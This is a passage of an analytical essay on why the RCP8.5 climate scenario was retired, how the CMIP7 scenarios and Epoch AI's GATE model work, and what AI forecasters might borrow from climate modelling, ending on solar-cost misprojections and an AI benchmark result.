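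RCP8.5 also looked more realistic in 2011 than it does now. Global emissions had grown by 30 per cent in ten years, and they roughly tracked RCP8.5 until the early 2010s (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, 2026, *Factcheck*). The scenario's fivefold rise in coal use over ninety years required growth of only about 1.8 per cent a year, less than half the rate at which coal use had grown in the previous decade. Skeptical Science's *Moving away from high-end emissions scenarios* warns against judging the scenario in hindsight for this reason. Many researchers around 2010 expected about 4 °C of warming by 2100, and in 2008 Pielke and co-authors had criticised baselines for assuming too much progress on emissions without any policy.

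### The criticism from 2017 to 2020

In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world's recoverable coal reserves could support the coal use in RCP8.5. McSweeney and colleagues report that the two called a fivefold rise in coal use "exceptionally unlikely".

The strength of this objection depends on what counts as available coal. Reserves are known deposits that companies can extract at current prices with current technology. Resources are far larger because they also include deposits that nobody has found yet or that cost too much to mine now. Higher prices or better mining methods can turn resources into reserves. The designers of the CMIP7 scenarios accept this reasoning for their own High scenario, which burns considerably more fossil fuel than today's reserves but less than the estimated resources. Using more coal than the known reserves therefore does not by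 itself make a scenario impossible, but it does require people to keep paying to dig deeper while the alternatives get cheaper.

Critics next objected to how people used RCP8.5. In 2019 Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist, and Ritchie wrote that business as usual now meant about 3 °C of warming, less than the 4 or 5 °C many people assumed. In January 2020 Hausfather and Glen Peters asked readers of *Nature* to "stop using the worst-case scenario for climate warming as the most likely outcome". They argued that RCP8.5 was becoming less plausible every year because clean energy was getting cheaper and coal use had levelled off.

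Some climate scientists thought the complaint was mostly about words. Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop the term "business as usual" but didn't consider that a very substantive change. Others defended running the scenario because some risks appear only at high levels of warming. They also pointed out that warming can release more carbon dioxide and methane from natural sources, so human emissions below those of RCP8.5 might still lead to more forcing than modellers expected. These are good reasons to keep a high scenario for research, but they don't justify presenting its results as what will happen if governments do nothing.

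In *RCP 8.5 is officially bollox*, Liebreich recalls predicting in December 2019 that within ten years it would become clear that RCP8.5 was no longer plausible. By his own account, the prediction came true more than three years early. He was forecasting what experts would come to think, which anyone could check by 2030.

### What replaced it in 2026

Van Vuuren and colleagues, who designed the CMIP7 scenarios, write that the high emissions of the previous round "have become implausible". They are referring to SSP5-8.5, which had succeeded RCP8.5 as the highest scenario. They cite trends in the cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy, and recent trends in emissions. They also say that plausibility is a subjective judgement and that the real future might fall outside the range of their scenarios.

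Modelling teams then turned the designs into figures, which the organisers released on 1 September. In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) ran these through 841 versions of a simple climate model to reflect uncertainty about how the climate responds. The table gives his results and, in brackets, the range covering 90 per cent of the runs.

| Scenario | What happens | CO2 emitted 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming in 2100 (°C) |
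|---|---|---|---|
| High | Governments roll back current climate policies | 3,820 | 3.3 (2.6–4.4) |
| High-to-Low | Emissions stay high to mid-century, then fall to net zero by 2100 | 2,566 | 2.8 (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 2,814 | 2.9 (2.2–3.9) |
| Medium-to-Low | Like Medium until 2040, then net zero by 2100 | 1,757 | 2.3 (1.7–3.3) |
| Low | Warming likely stays below 2 °C | 673 | 1.8 (1.3–2.7) |
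| Low-to-Negative | Warming overshoots 1.5 °C, then large-scale carbon removal | 384 | 1.7 (1.2–2.5) |
| Very Low | As little overshoot of 1.5 °C as plausible | 310 | 1.6 (1.1–2.5) |

The new scenarios' central estimates of warming for 2100 run from 1.6 to 3.3 °C. The previous set gives 1.5 to 4.7 °C in the same climate model, so the narrower range comes from the emissions, not from any new finding about the climate. The top scenarios of the three previous generations all reached between 4.6 and 4.9 °C.

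The bottom of the range has also moved. Some of the earlier low scenarios had emissions falling quickly from 2020, which didn't happen. Even in the Very Low scenario, warming now peaks at about 1.8 °C before it declines. The Low-to-Negative scenario depends on removing 2,360 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air by 2150, about sixty years of emissions at today's rate.

The designers also stopped using baselines without climate policy, because many countries had climate policies by 2025 and a world with none was no longer a useful starting point. The Medium scenario includes current policies but leaves out pledges that no policy supports yet. In the High scenario, countries turn inward and renewables may stop getting cheaper, for instance because materials for batteries and solar panels become scarce. Van Vuuren and colleagues state that High is neither business as usual nor a no-policy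 reference, and that readers shouldn't treat Medium as the most likely outcome.

Lower emissions don't rule out severe warming. The Medium scenario has about a 3 per cent chance of reaching 4 °C of warming by 2100 and a 25 per cent chance by 2150. Hausfather and colleagues add that the High scenario, continued to 2150, reaches about the same warming as RCP8.5. Research on the damage from 4 or 5 °C of warming is therefore still relevant, but such warming would probably come later than RCP8.5 implied.

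### How much of the change was progress

Hausfather and colleagues estimate that climate policy and clean technology have reduced expected warming in 2100 by about 0.7 °C. This is the difference between the average of the baselines in the IPCC's latest scenario database, about 3.5 °C, and an early version of the new Medium scenario, 2.8 °C. Medium is about 1.7 °C cooler in 2100 than RCP8.5, but they don't credit policy and technology with the full difference because RCP8.5 was never the expected outcome. The other 1 °C is the difference between RCP8.5 and a typical baseline.

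Some other estimates suggest a similar starting point. Before the 2015 Paris Agreement, the International Energy Agency expected 3.5 °C of warming without further action. Climate Action Tracker, which follows government policies, lowered its projection from 3.6 °C in 2015 to 2.6 °C in 2026, a somewhat larger drop. Hausfather and colleagues say their method may understate the progress since 2011, because many of the baselines already include some of the fall in clean energy costs.

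The average baseline is still a weak substitute for knowing what would have happened, because it depends on what modellers chose to publish. The 90th percentile has the same problem. The 0.7 °C figure is best read as rough, but it is much easier to defend than 1.7 °C.

longform.social quotes Roger Pielke Jr., a climate policy writer and long-time critic of RCP8.5, as writing that the scenarios which dominated climate research "describe impossible futures". If RCP8.5 was never possible, its retirement corrects an old mistake instead of recording progress. In *The Retreat Continues* (2026), Pielke says that tens of thousands of studies now need careful reconsideration. He also argues that current and pledged policies put the world below the forcing in RCP4.5, which researchers once presented as a success for aggressive climate policy. His own figures for those policies run from about 4.1 to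 5.7 W/m², and only the part of that range below 4.5 supports his claim.

Pielke also says that the CMIP7 designers declared SSP3-7.0, the second-highest scenario of the previous round, implausible. They named only SSP5-8.5, but his reading is reasonable because they meant their High scenario to have the highest plausible emissions, and SSP3-7.0 has higher emissions.

The designers' three reasons all concern developments largely after 2011, so they support the view that RCP8.5 was once plausible but later became implausible. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi's coal argument, if correct, would have applied from the start. Even the scientists closest to the scenarios describe RCP8.5's plausibility differently. Detlef van Vuuren told McSweeney and colleagues that it had "never been a likely outcome", while Chris Smith, a co-author of the CMIP7 paper, said that it wasn't implausible in 2010 and "we've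 now made it an implausible future".

Both can be right, because an outcome with a 3 per cent chance is unlikely but still plausible by the CMIP7 definition, which requires only a non-negligible likelihood. Hausfather and colleagues concede that a tripling of emissions may never have been particularly plausible, but think a doubling was possible. The evidence seems to fit this middle position best. To show that RCP8.5 was impossible in 2011, Pielke would need to show that people could not have mined the coal at any realistic price, and the difference between reserves and resources makes that hard.

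### Why nobody can simply score it

Emissions over the past decade have been closer to RCP4.5 than to RCP8.5. This is weaker evidence of a mistake than it would be for an ordinary forecast, because RCP8.5 described what would happen without climate policy, and governments adopted climate policies.

Suppose an engineer tells a town that its bridge will collapse within ten years without repairs. The town repairs the bridge, and it is still standing ten years later. The engineer may have saved the bridge, or it may have been sound before the repairs. The repaired bridge would be standing in either case, so finding out would require examining the old steel.

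Modellers can check some of the assumptions behind RCP8.5 without knowing what the world would have done without climate policy. For example, the scenario assumed a population of 12 billion in 2100, which now looks too high because the updated SSP2 storyline has 9.9 billion. Few people would attribute the difference to climate policy.

The cost of clean energy is harder to judge. If solar panels had become cheap without government help, emissions would have grown more slowly anyway, and RCP8.5 would have been wrong about technology. But Hausfather and colleagues point out that American government research in the 1970s, German and Japanese subsidies, and later Chinese investment all helped lower costs. Some of that support was climate policy and some had other motives. Nobody can say exactly how wrong RCP8.5 was, because the fall in costs can't be divided neatly between policy and technology.

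The scenario's own contribution is even harder to estimate. Studies that used RCP8.5 may have persuaded some governments to act, which would make the scenario partly self-defeating. The 0.7 °C estimate doesn't measure this effect, because it covers every cause of cheaper energy and stronger policy since the baselines were written. Anyone whose alarming scenario fails to come true can claim that the warning worked, but this is credible only with separate evidence of who acted on the scenario and how much difference their actions made.

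### President Trump's use of the retirement

On 16 May 2026 President Trump wrote on social media that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee", presumably the IPCC, had just admitted that its RCP8.5 projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" McSweeney and colleagues point out that the IPCC doesn't produce or own these scenarios, that it had published nothing calling one wrong, and that RCP8.5 was not a forecast. According to Science Feedback, websites that reported the news called the scenario "junk science" and said that climate advocates had exaggerated the risks.

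A White House order of May 2025 had criticized RCP8.5 more carefully. It said that the scenario relied on highly unlikely assumptions, such as burning more coal than the estimated recoverable reserves, and that presenting it as a likely outcome was misleading. Hausfather and Peters had made the second point five years earlier. Hausfather and colleagues found it ironic that Trump attacked RCP8.5 while his administration was rolling back climate policy and keeping coal plants open, which is roughly what happens at the start of the new High scenario.

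Climate researchers revise their scenarios every several years, which includes dropping outdated ones. But because so many papers had called RCP8.5 "business as usual", its removal could look like an admission that the main forecast had failed. The removal would have been harder to present that way if researchers had consistently called RCP8.5 a stress case, meaning a scenario that tests how bad things could get, and had said from the start what would make them drop it.

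### Labels and retirement rules for AI scenarios

None of these works discusses AI scenarios, so any lesson for AI is an inference from what happened to RCP8.5.

People who write AI scenarios should label a stress case in its name, so that the label appears on every chart. With the RCPs, a warning in the original paper was not enough. Van Vuuren and colleagues said in 2011 that the RCPs were not forecasts, and Moss and colleagues gave a more specific warning, but many users probably worked from the data files and read neither paper. "Stress case: no new safety rules, fast automation of AI research" is a clumsy name, but it would be difficult to mistake for a prediction. The CMIP7 name "High" is clearer than "8.5", but readers can't tell from it that the scenario assumes governments have rolled back their policies, and Pielke expects some people to use it as a baseline anyway.

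Publishing a more moderate no-new-policy scenario alongside the stress case would also help. The RCP organisers left out a middle scenario, perhaps so that nobody would treat it as the forecast, and many readers treated the highest one as the forecast instead.

A retirement rule would have been fairly easy to write for RCP8.5. At steady growth of 1.8 per cent a year, coal use would rise by about 20 per cent in a decade. The organisers could have promised in 2011 to review the scenario if coal use rose by less than 10 per cent over the next ten years. Since coal use levelled off, they would probably have reviewed RCP8.5 around 2021, five years before its retirement. Critics could not have called the review an admission of error, because the organisers would have promised it in advance.

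An AI stress case might assume that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete doubles every three months, which is a sixteenfold increase in a year. Its publisher could promise to retire it if the increase over the first year is less than fourfold. The publisher should also state that if a government restricts AI development in the meantime, the scenario will no longer apply but won't have been shown to be wrong. Making this distinction in advance would prevent much of the argument that followed RCP8.5. The rule should also require a new stress case when the old one is retired, because planners will still need to know how bad things could plausibly get.

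An AI scenario with near dates is easier to check than a scenario that ends in 2100, but the outcome doesn't show what would have happened if people had acted differently. Suppose a scenario describes a serious AI accident in 2028, several companies tighten their controls in 2027, and no accident happens. That outcome would fit both the claim that the scenario helped to prevent an accident and the claim that the danger was never real.

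AI researchers may even be worse off here than climate researchers. Hausfather and colleagues could estimate 0.7 °C only because many modelling teams had published baselines before most of the policies took effect. To allow a similar estimate, AI modellers could publish several projections now that assume the laws and company safety commitments in force on a stated date, much as the Medium scenario keeps 2025 policies. If a company later changed its plans after reading a scenario, researchers could compare the result with those projections, but they still wouldn't know whether the projections would have been right without the change.

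## GATE, an economic model of AI built like a climate model

To publish projections that assume today's laws, AI researchers need a model that turns stated assumptions into numbers. The research organisation Epoch AI released one in March 2025, called GATE (the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model). It is probably the most literal transfer of climate modelling to AI so far. Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025), in *GATE*, call it an integrated assessment model, after the models that link the economy to energy and climate. GATE links the economy to computing instead. People invest in AI, the money buys computing power, the computing power lets AI do more of the world's work, output rises, and part of the extra output goes back into AI. Anyone can change the inputs on a website and rerun the model. The starting values, and so the results, reflect the world at about the beginning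 of 2025.

### From money to computing power

The first part of GATE calculates how much computing a dollar buys. AI developers count computing in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as a multiplication. In early 2025 a dollar spent on a leading chip bought about 10¹⁸ operations a year. Hardware research raises that number, and software research makes each operation achieve more. GATE multiplies operations by software efficiency to get "effective compute", its single measure of what goes into AI.

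Both kinds of efficiency follow the same rule, which for software is:

*g = θ · R^λ / S^φ*

Here *g* is the yearly growth rate of software efficiency, *R* is research spending and *S* is the efficiency already reached. The modellers set the constant *θ* to reproduce recent growth of about 70 per cent a year. The exponent *λ* (0.14 by default) controls how much extra spending helps. At that value, a hundredfold increase in spending less than doubles the growth rate. The exponent *φ* (0.32) reflects ideas getting harder to find, and each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by about a fifth. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth, because progress comes from research inside the model but fades unless research keeps expanding. A further factor slows progress as efficiency approaches an assumed ceiling.

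The stock of chips, *Q*, measured in operations a year, changes like this:

*yearly change in Q = I · H − δ · Q*

*I* is the dollar value of the new chips and *H* is hardware efficiency (operations a year per dollar). *δ* is the share of chips that fail or go out of date each year, about 30 per cent. Effective compute is *Q* times *S*, so better software improves every chip in use, not only the new ones, as better hardware does.

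Buying chips in a hurry costs extra, because factories take about two years to build. If *x* is the year's new capacity as a share of the existing stock, the total cost is:

*cost = (Q / H) · ((1 + a·x)^χ − 1) / (a·χ)*

The default for *a*, the time it takes to expand without much strain, is two years. The exponent *χ*, which sets how steeply costs rise, is 4. With these values, adding a tenth of the existing stock in one year costs about a third more than the normal price, and doubling the stock in one year costs ten times as much as normal.

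### From computing power to automated tasks

Developers can use their computing power to train a larger system or to run the systems they have. Running a system for longer on each problem also lets it do harder tasks, which partly makes up for less training:

*E = L · ι^(1/m)*

*L* is the size of the largest training run, *ι* is how many times more computing the system may use on a task than the minimum, and *m* is the exchange rate between running and training. By default *ι* can go up to 100,000 and *m* is 2, so long running times can make a system as capable as one with about 300 times as much training. *E* is the resulting measure of capability, and it determines the share of tasks that AI can do, *f*:

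*f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) · (log E − log E₀) / (log T − log E₀)*

The share stays at *f₀*, which is 10 per cent, until capability reaches *E₀*. It then rises until capability reaches *T*, when AI can do every task in the economy. The default for *T* is about 3 × 10³⁶ effective operations, and *E₀* is nearly a million times smaller. Between *E₀* and *T*, each tenfold increase in *E* automates another 15 per cent of tasks.

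For every task AI can do, the model calculates the number of "digital workers" as *N = c / r*, where *c* is the computing power devoted to the task and *r* is the amount needed to match one human worker. By default, *r* ranges from 10¹⁵ operations a year for the easiest tasks to 10²⁴ for the hardest. At the start of 2025, the computing power available to run AI was about 10²⁸ operations a year. That could supply ten trillion digital workers for the easiest task but only 10,000 for the hardest, even if AI could do it.

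### From automated tasks to output

The last part is close to a textbook growth model:

*Y = A · W^(1−α) · K^α*

*Y* is world output, *K* is physical capital such as buildings and machines, and *α* (0.35) is how strongly output depends on that capital. *A* is general productivity, which the modellers hold constant. (An optional term for land and natural resources has no effect by default.) *W* combines the work done on all tasks:

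*W = (∫ wᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ)*

The integral sums over all tasks, and *wᵢ* is the number of human and digital workers on task *i*. The parameter *ρ* (−0.65 by default) controls how well plentiful work on one task can replace scarce work on another. Because *ρ* is negative, scarce work on some tasks limits the value of plentiful work on others. For example, a thousand AI accountants are of little use to a builder who can't find an electrician.

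Suppose AI does 30 per cent of tasks in unlimited quantity and nobody changes jobs. With GATE's default values, output is 43 per cent higher than without automation, and more AI of the same kind can't raise it further. If the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, output is instead 80 per cent higher. Spread over four years, that is growth of about 16 per cent a year, even without more factories. So GATE can produce extraordinary growth long before AI does every task, despite the bottlenecks.

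### One run with the default values

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that when GATE runs with its default inputs, the world invests about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24 per cent of its output. The major AI firms actually spent roughly $200 billion in 2024.

The money pays for chips and research, and training runs grow. The largest training run starts at 5 × 10²⁵ operations. By the formulas above, its effective compute has to grow about 230-fold before automation rises above its starting level of 10 per cent, and about 4,800-fold before AI can do 30 per cent of tasks. Potlogea and Ho report that world output may grow by more than 20 per cent a year at that point. What they call explosive growth, above 30 per cent a year, requires AI to do 50 to 70 per cent of tasks. GATE's default run gives growth of 23 per cent for 2027, compared with a recent average of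 about 3 per cent.

The hosts of *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about GATE, found the 2027 figure hard to believe, and Potlogea and Ho themselves call it extremely unlikely. They therefore tried a more cautious run, in which investors act as if each dollar of research spending were worth ten cents and see an even chance that automation will stop at 30 per cent of tasks, and workers displaced by AI never move to other tasks. Growth still reaches 12 per cent a year when AI can do 40 per cent of tasks and becomes explosive around full automation.

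This result follows partly from Erdil and colleagues' assumption that full automation always becomes possible eventually. Investors in the cautious run doubt that it is possible, so the run shows that such doubts would delay explosive growth, but not what would happen if they were correct.

The world did not invest $25 trillion in AI in 2025, so the condition for the 2027 growth figure was not met. The investment figure is also hard to score, because it is the amount that would be best for the world under the model's assumptions. Actual investment was far lower, so either the world invests far too little or the model is wrong. Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some evidence of underinvestment, though they admit they can't identify its main cause. An error in the model seems more likely, since otherwise investors worldwide would be passing up an enormous profit.

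### DICE and GATE, link by link

The climate model most like GATE is DICE, the Dynamic Integrated Model of Climate and the Economy, which the economist William Nordhaus developed. GATE and DICE have much the same structure. *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2023) presents a revised version of DICE.

| | DICE | GATE |
|---|---|---|
| What produces output | Workers, capital and technology | The same, with digital workers added |
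| What builds up | Carbon dioxide in the air and oceans | Effective compute |
| What the build-up causes | Radiative forcing, then warming | A larger share of tasks that AI can do |
| How this affects output | Climate damage lowers it | Automation raises it |
| Who decides | One planner, who chooses how much to save and how far to cut emissions | One planner, who divides output and computing power between their uses |

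Even the central equations look alike. In DICE, forcing depends on the amount of carbon in the air:

*F = κ · log₂(M / M₀) + F′*

*F* is the forcing, *M* is the carbon now in the air, and *M₀* is the amount before industrialisation, 588 billion tonnes. *F′* is the forcing from other causes. Each doubling of carbon adds the same forcing, *κ*, just as in GATE each tenfold increase in *E* adds the same share of tasks.

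The evidence for the two equations is very different. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026), which adds AI to the 2023 version of DICE, notes that the link between carbon and forcing comes from empirical evidence and climate models. The next step, from forcing to temperature, is less certain but still based on physics. In the version that *Baumol's Climate Disease* (2023) uses, a doubling of carbon eventually warms the planet by 3.1 °C. Erdil and colleagues chose the logarithm in their automation formula because it is simple, and they say any other curve could replace it.

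One link in DICE, the damage function that converts warming into lost output, has no physical law behind it. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes this function as the most contested part of such models. Nordhaus's version puts the loss at roughly 2 per cent of output for 3 °C of warming, and several recent lines of research suggest that this is far too low. Damage in DICE rises with the square of the warming (*Optimal Climate Strategy with Mitigation, Carbon Removal, and Solar Geoengineering*, 2019), so 6 °C would reduce output by about 8 per cent, but nobody has observed a world economy at either temperature.

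But the damage function is the last step in DICE, so someone who rejects it can still use the model to calculate how much warming a given path of emissions would cause. GATE's weakest step, the automation formula, comes in the middle, and someone who rejects it can only use the model to estimate how much computing the money would buy.

The feedback also runs in opposite directions in the two models. In DICE, more output causes more damage, which lowers output. In GATE, more output pays for more computing, which raises output further, so a mistake about automation grows each time the loop repeats. Diminishing returns to research and the cost of rushing slow the loop, but how much they slow it is also uncertain.

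### What supports the path from computing to automation

Some of the evidence behind GATE is good. Researchers have found scaling laws, simple formulas that predict an AI system's performance from the computing power and data used to train it. They have also measured how quickly better software reduces the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on an image or language test. It halves about every 8 to 16 months, depending on the study. Both findings support the idea that more effective compute produces more capable systems.

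Neither finding shows how much computing it takes to do an accountant's or a nurse's job. Scaling laws for language models mostly predict how well a system guesses the next piece of text. Erdil and colleagues rely on a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra for the computing needed to automate everything, which she estimated by comparison with the human brain and with evolution. They also cite Hans Moravec's 1976 comparison of computers with the brain's visual system, which implied human-like computer vision by about 2016, and they say this forecast looks remarkably accurate. That is encouraging, but one success with vision is weak evidence about work in general.

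The permitted range for *T* is 10³³ to 10⁴¹ operations, a factor of 100 million. The IPCC's long-standing range for climate sensitivity, 1.5 to 4.5 °C, covers a factor of three. This comparison exaggerates GATE's uncertainty, because computing grows exponentially. Erdil and colleagues assume that computing for AI currently grows about 100,000-fold in a decade, and at that pace a factor of 100 million takes 16 years. If the other defaults stay as they are, the largest training run needs to grow only sixfold before automation starts to rise at the low end of the range. At the high end it needs to grow about 24,000-fold, and a government would prepare very differently for that case.

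Other inputs are just as uncertain. The limit on software progress could be anywhere from 50 times to 100 million times the 2025 level, and the paper gives the default as 10,000 in one place and 100,000 in another. Erdil and colleagues call this number highly speculative and say they have only weak evidence for how early automation begins on the way to *T*.

Unlike atmospheric carbon dioxide, the share of tasks automated can't be measured with an instrument. The modellers infer the 10 per cent starting value partly from the share of world output that went to computing in the 2000s. If another team claimed that the true figure was 5 per cent, the modellers could not settle the disagreement by measurement.

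GATE includes some measured physics, mainly in the limits on chips and on the heat that computers can safely release. The heat limit caps computing at 2 × 10³⁸ operations a year, about 20 billion times the computing power available to run AI at the start of 2025, so it has no practical effect on the early years of a simulation.

Delays in moving data between chips are another physical limit, and they may matter sooner. Erdil and colleagues cite research suggesting that these delays could severely limit training runs beyond 10²⁸ to 10³¹ operations. With the model's default values, full automation would require a run of roughly 10³⁰ actual operations even if software had reached its ceiling. The model leaves this limit out because effective compute doesn't distinguish calculations that chips can do in parallel from those that must be done in order. It also leaves out shortages of training data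 and, because its curve is smooth, sudden jumps in capability.

### A single planner for the whole world

One imaginary decision-maker, the "social planner", makes every choice in GATE. Each year the planner divides world output between consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital, and divides computing power between training and running AI. The planner's aim is to make this total as large as possible:

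*sum over all years t of e^(−(β − n)·t) · (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η)*

*c* is consumption per person, *β* is the rate at which the planner discounts the future (5 per cent a year), and *n* is population growth (0.25 per cent a year). *η* (1.45) determines how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. A computer looks for the best plan by starting with a guess and improving it step by step. In the default run, the planner knows from the start how much computing each further task will take.

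This planner has no rivals, so no company in GATE hides a breakthrough, holds back a system it has already trained or speeds up because it fears a competitor. The modellers say they used a planner partly to avoid arbitrary assumptions about markets, and they admit the choice may misstate the pace of progress. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed GATE for Epoch, points out that under standard assumptions a planner and a competitive market reach the same result, apart from the side effects of research. This is a reasonable defence for an industry with many small firms, but a handful of companies build the most advanced AI systems.

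Governments appear only as settings that the user can change, such as a cap on the size of training runs or a tax on hardware, to see how much they delay automation. The planner would never choose a delay, because the model includes no risks from AI. Golub makes a similar criticism of the research add-on, which assumes that companies do too little AI research because others share the benefits. Golub notes that companies also ignore risks such as loss of control over weapons, so slower development might be better for society.

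GATE has no equivalent of climate damage, which is a useful part of the climate design. The planner in DICE cuts emissions because warming does damage, and much of the model's purpose is to find the right balance between the cost of cutting emissions and the cost of that damage. An AI version could include a chance of serious accidents that depends on how fast capability grows. The modellers would have little evidence for the size of that risk, but they have little evidence for *T* either.

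Climate modellers have also built models without a single planner. *How Cooperation and Competition Arise in Regional Climate Policies* (2022) treats RICE, a regional version of DICE, as a game between regions with their own interests. AI modellers could model three or four companies and two governments the same way, although the results would depend heavily on what each player knew about the others.

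### Whether it helps to make assumptions explicit

Epoch AI never presented GATE as a way to predict dates. *GATE* (2025), which announced the model, advises against reading the results as precise predictions and calls the model's immediate jump in AI spending unrealistic. In its user guide, Epoch AI describes the results as conditional forecasts that don't represent its own views. It also warns that the computer sometimes fails to find the best plan, and suggests changing the inputs slightly to see whether a strange result disappears.

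The best argument for such a model is that its users have to state their assumptions. Golub writes that the equations provide "a starting point to argue about". Someone who says that AI will transform the economy by 2035 can leave many assumptions unstated, but a GATE user has to choose values for *T*, *ρ* and the returns to research. Another user can then change one of them and see whether the conclusion still holds. Golub doubts that *ρ* should stay fixed for decades, because AI systems that assist workers today may supervise or replace them later.

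This defence covers only the assumptions that users can change. Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI forecasting, reviewed GATE and thought it effectively ignored AI systems much faster or better than people. He called some of its assumptions about this "fatal" and suspected that no choice of inputs would reproduce his views. Potlogea and Ho concede part of the point. Some researchers expect AI to improve its own software very quickly while the rest of the economy barely changes, but GATE can produce software progress that fast only if the whole economy grows by more than 1,000 per cent a year.

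Greenblatt thinks GATE's projections are too slow, while economists complain that it leaves out robots and the time firms need to adopt new technology. Potlogea and Ho cite this criticism from both sides as one reason to take the results seriously. It is a weak reason, because errors in opposite directions may not cancel out. GATE seems more useful for finding which assumptions matter than for judging how likely explosive growth is.

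### Which numbers AI modellers could share

DICE takes population and technology as external inputs (*Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, 2025), so researchers can supply both from a common table. *Scenario-based actuarial climate risk assessment via calibration of the DICE model* (2025) does this with data from the SSPs.

A table of this kind would work less well for GATE. Population growth is an input, but the model calculates income, computing power and the efficiency of chips and software.

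AI modellers could still share starting values. GATE begins with world output of $110 trillion, a labour force of 3.6 billion, 10¹⁸ operations a year per dollar and a largest training run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Modellers can check these values against public data, or at least estimate them from it, if each figure has a date.

Nobody can check the automation formula in the same way, so modellers could agree on three versions, with *T* at 10³³, 3 × 10³⁶ and 10⁴¹, and run all three, much as climate modellers run several storylines. This would make their results comparable, though no more likely to be right. It would also start the benchmarking of models of AI against each other that Erdil and colleagues say the field lacks.

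Greenblatt's review shows why it would be useful for models to share starting values and an automation formula. He ran GATE's fast preset, which uses 95th-percentile inputs, and got much slower progress than he expects in his own middle case. He couldn't tell which inputs differed from those in earlier models. If the models had shared these parts, he would have known to look for the difference in the other equations.

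## Solar costs and AI benchmarks as tests of sudden change

GATE's automation curve is smooth, so the model can't produce a sudden jump in what AI can do. If AI advances in jumps while the drivers of climate change move gradually, AI researchers have a reason not to copy climate scenarios. Whether a change counts as a discontinuity depends on both its size and the earlier trend. Solar power is a good test on the climate side, because its cost fell far faster than climate modellers had projected.

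### How the models missed cheap solar power

Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of a solar power system would fall between 2010 and 2020. They came from nine teams that run integrated assessment models. The projections averaged a fall of 2.6 per cent a year, and all were below 6 per cent. The actual fall was 15 per cent a year. The teams reported their projections in 2014, four years into the period.

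A solar system that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost $77 in 2020 if costs had fallen at the average projected rate, and $54 if they had fallen by 6 per cent a year. Costs actually fell by 15 per cent a year, which brought the price down to $20.

The longer record suggests that this was not a discontinuity. Way and colleagues found that solar costs had been falling by roughly 10 per cent a year for several decades, which would have brought the $100 system down to about $35. (The comparison is rough because the long-run figure is for the cost of energy and the other is for the cost of the system.) Costs fell faster than the old trend, but the outcome was closer to it than the average projection was, so the modellers' error was mostly in not expecting the trend to continue.

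A simple rule did much better. Wright's law relates the cost of a technology to how much of it people have ever made:

*C = C₀ · (X / X₀)^(−b)*

*C* is the cost, *X* is cumulative production, and *C₀* and *X₀* are their starting values. The exponent *b* sets how much experience lowers the cost. Way and colleagues report that a 2010 forecast based on this law came far closer to the 2020 cost than any projection from the integrated assessment models at the time.

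Many of those models also include Wright's law, but modellers add a floor below which the cost can never fall and a cap on how fast anyone can build. Without these limits, a model with perfect foresight would build panels at an impossible speed, because building them makes later panels cheaper. But nobody knew where to set the limits, and actual costs have repeatedly fallen below the floors.

Assuming that solar would be built too slowly can by itself account for an error of this size. Suppose each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20 per cent. If cumulative production grows by 44 per cent a year, as solar output has over the past thirty years, the cost falls by about 11 per cent a year. If it grows by only 10 per cent a year, the cost falls by about 3 per cent a year, which is close to the average projection.

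*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) notes that most published work assumed solar deployment would slow down, partly because the sun doesn't always shine and storage was a problem. That expectation persisted into the 2020s. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) examines about 570 scenarios in the database behind the IPCC's sixth assessment, and in 85 per cent of them solar costs are higher than the paper's own median forecast. That forecast could be wrong, but several of the scenarios also have less solar capacity in 2040 than the world has today. The wind scenarios agree well with the paper's forecast, so the pessimism does not extend to renewables in general.

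Solar prices have also moved in a way that looks more like a jump. The trade journal pv magazine describes a comparison of 40 studies and 150 scenarios, none of which predicted the steep fall in solar prices after polysilicon, the raw material for most panels, collapsed in price as supply chains recovered from the pandemic. So climate drivers don't always move smoothly, and even when they do, scenario makers can badly misjudge the pace of change.

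### Ice sheets and ocean currents

The climate itself may also change suddenly if it passes a tipping point, a threshold beyond which part of the climate system reorganises, often abruptly or irreversibly. The 2021 physical science volume of the IPCC's sixth assessment treats the most worrying of these changes as "low-likelihood, high-impact" outcomes and describes them separately from its main projections.

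Sea level is the clearest example. Under the very high emissions of SSP5-8.5, the IPCC's likely range for 2100 is 0.63 to 1.01 metres above the 1995–2014 average. That range leaves out some processes that could break up ice sheets quickly, because scientists understand them poorly. The IPCC can't rule out a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100, and draws this case as a separate dashed line on its chart. An engineer can build a sea wall for a 1-metre rise and make the foundations strong enough to carry a higher wall later.

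The IPCC treats the Atlantic's main overturning current similarly. It expects the current to weaken this century and has medium confidence that it won't collapse before 2100, but still describes what a collapse would do to rainfall and monsoons.

Climate modellers can add an ice-sheet collapse at the end partly because ice sheets come late in the modelling chain. A collapse would not change the emissions path that drives the model, since climate modellers leave most feedback on the economy out of their scenarios. A jump in AI capability could change the pace of AI research, so an AI modeller can't always add it at the end.

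### One test leaps while the index climbs

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games in which an AI system must work out the rules for itself. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1 per cent, as The Decoder reported, and the best got 0.50 per cent. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard set-up.

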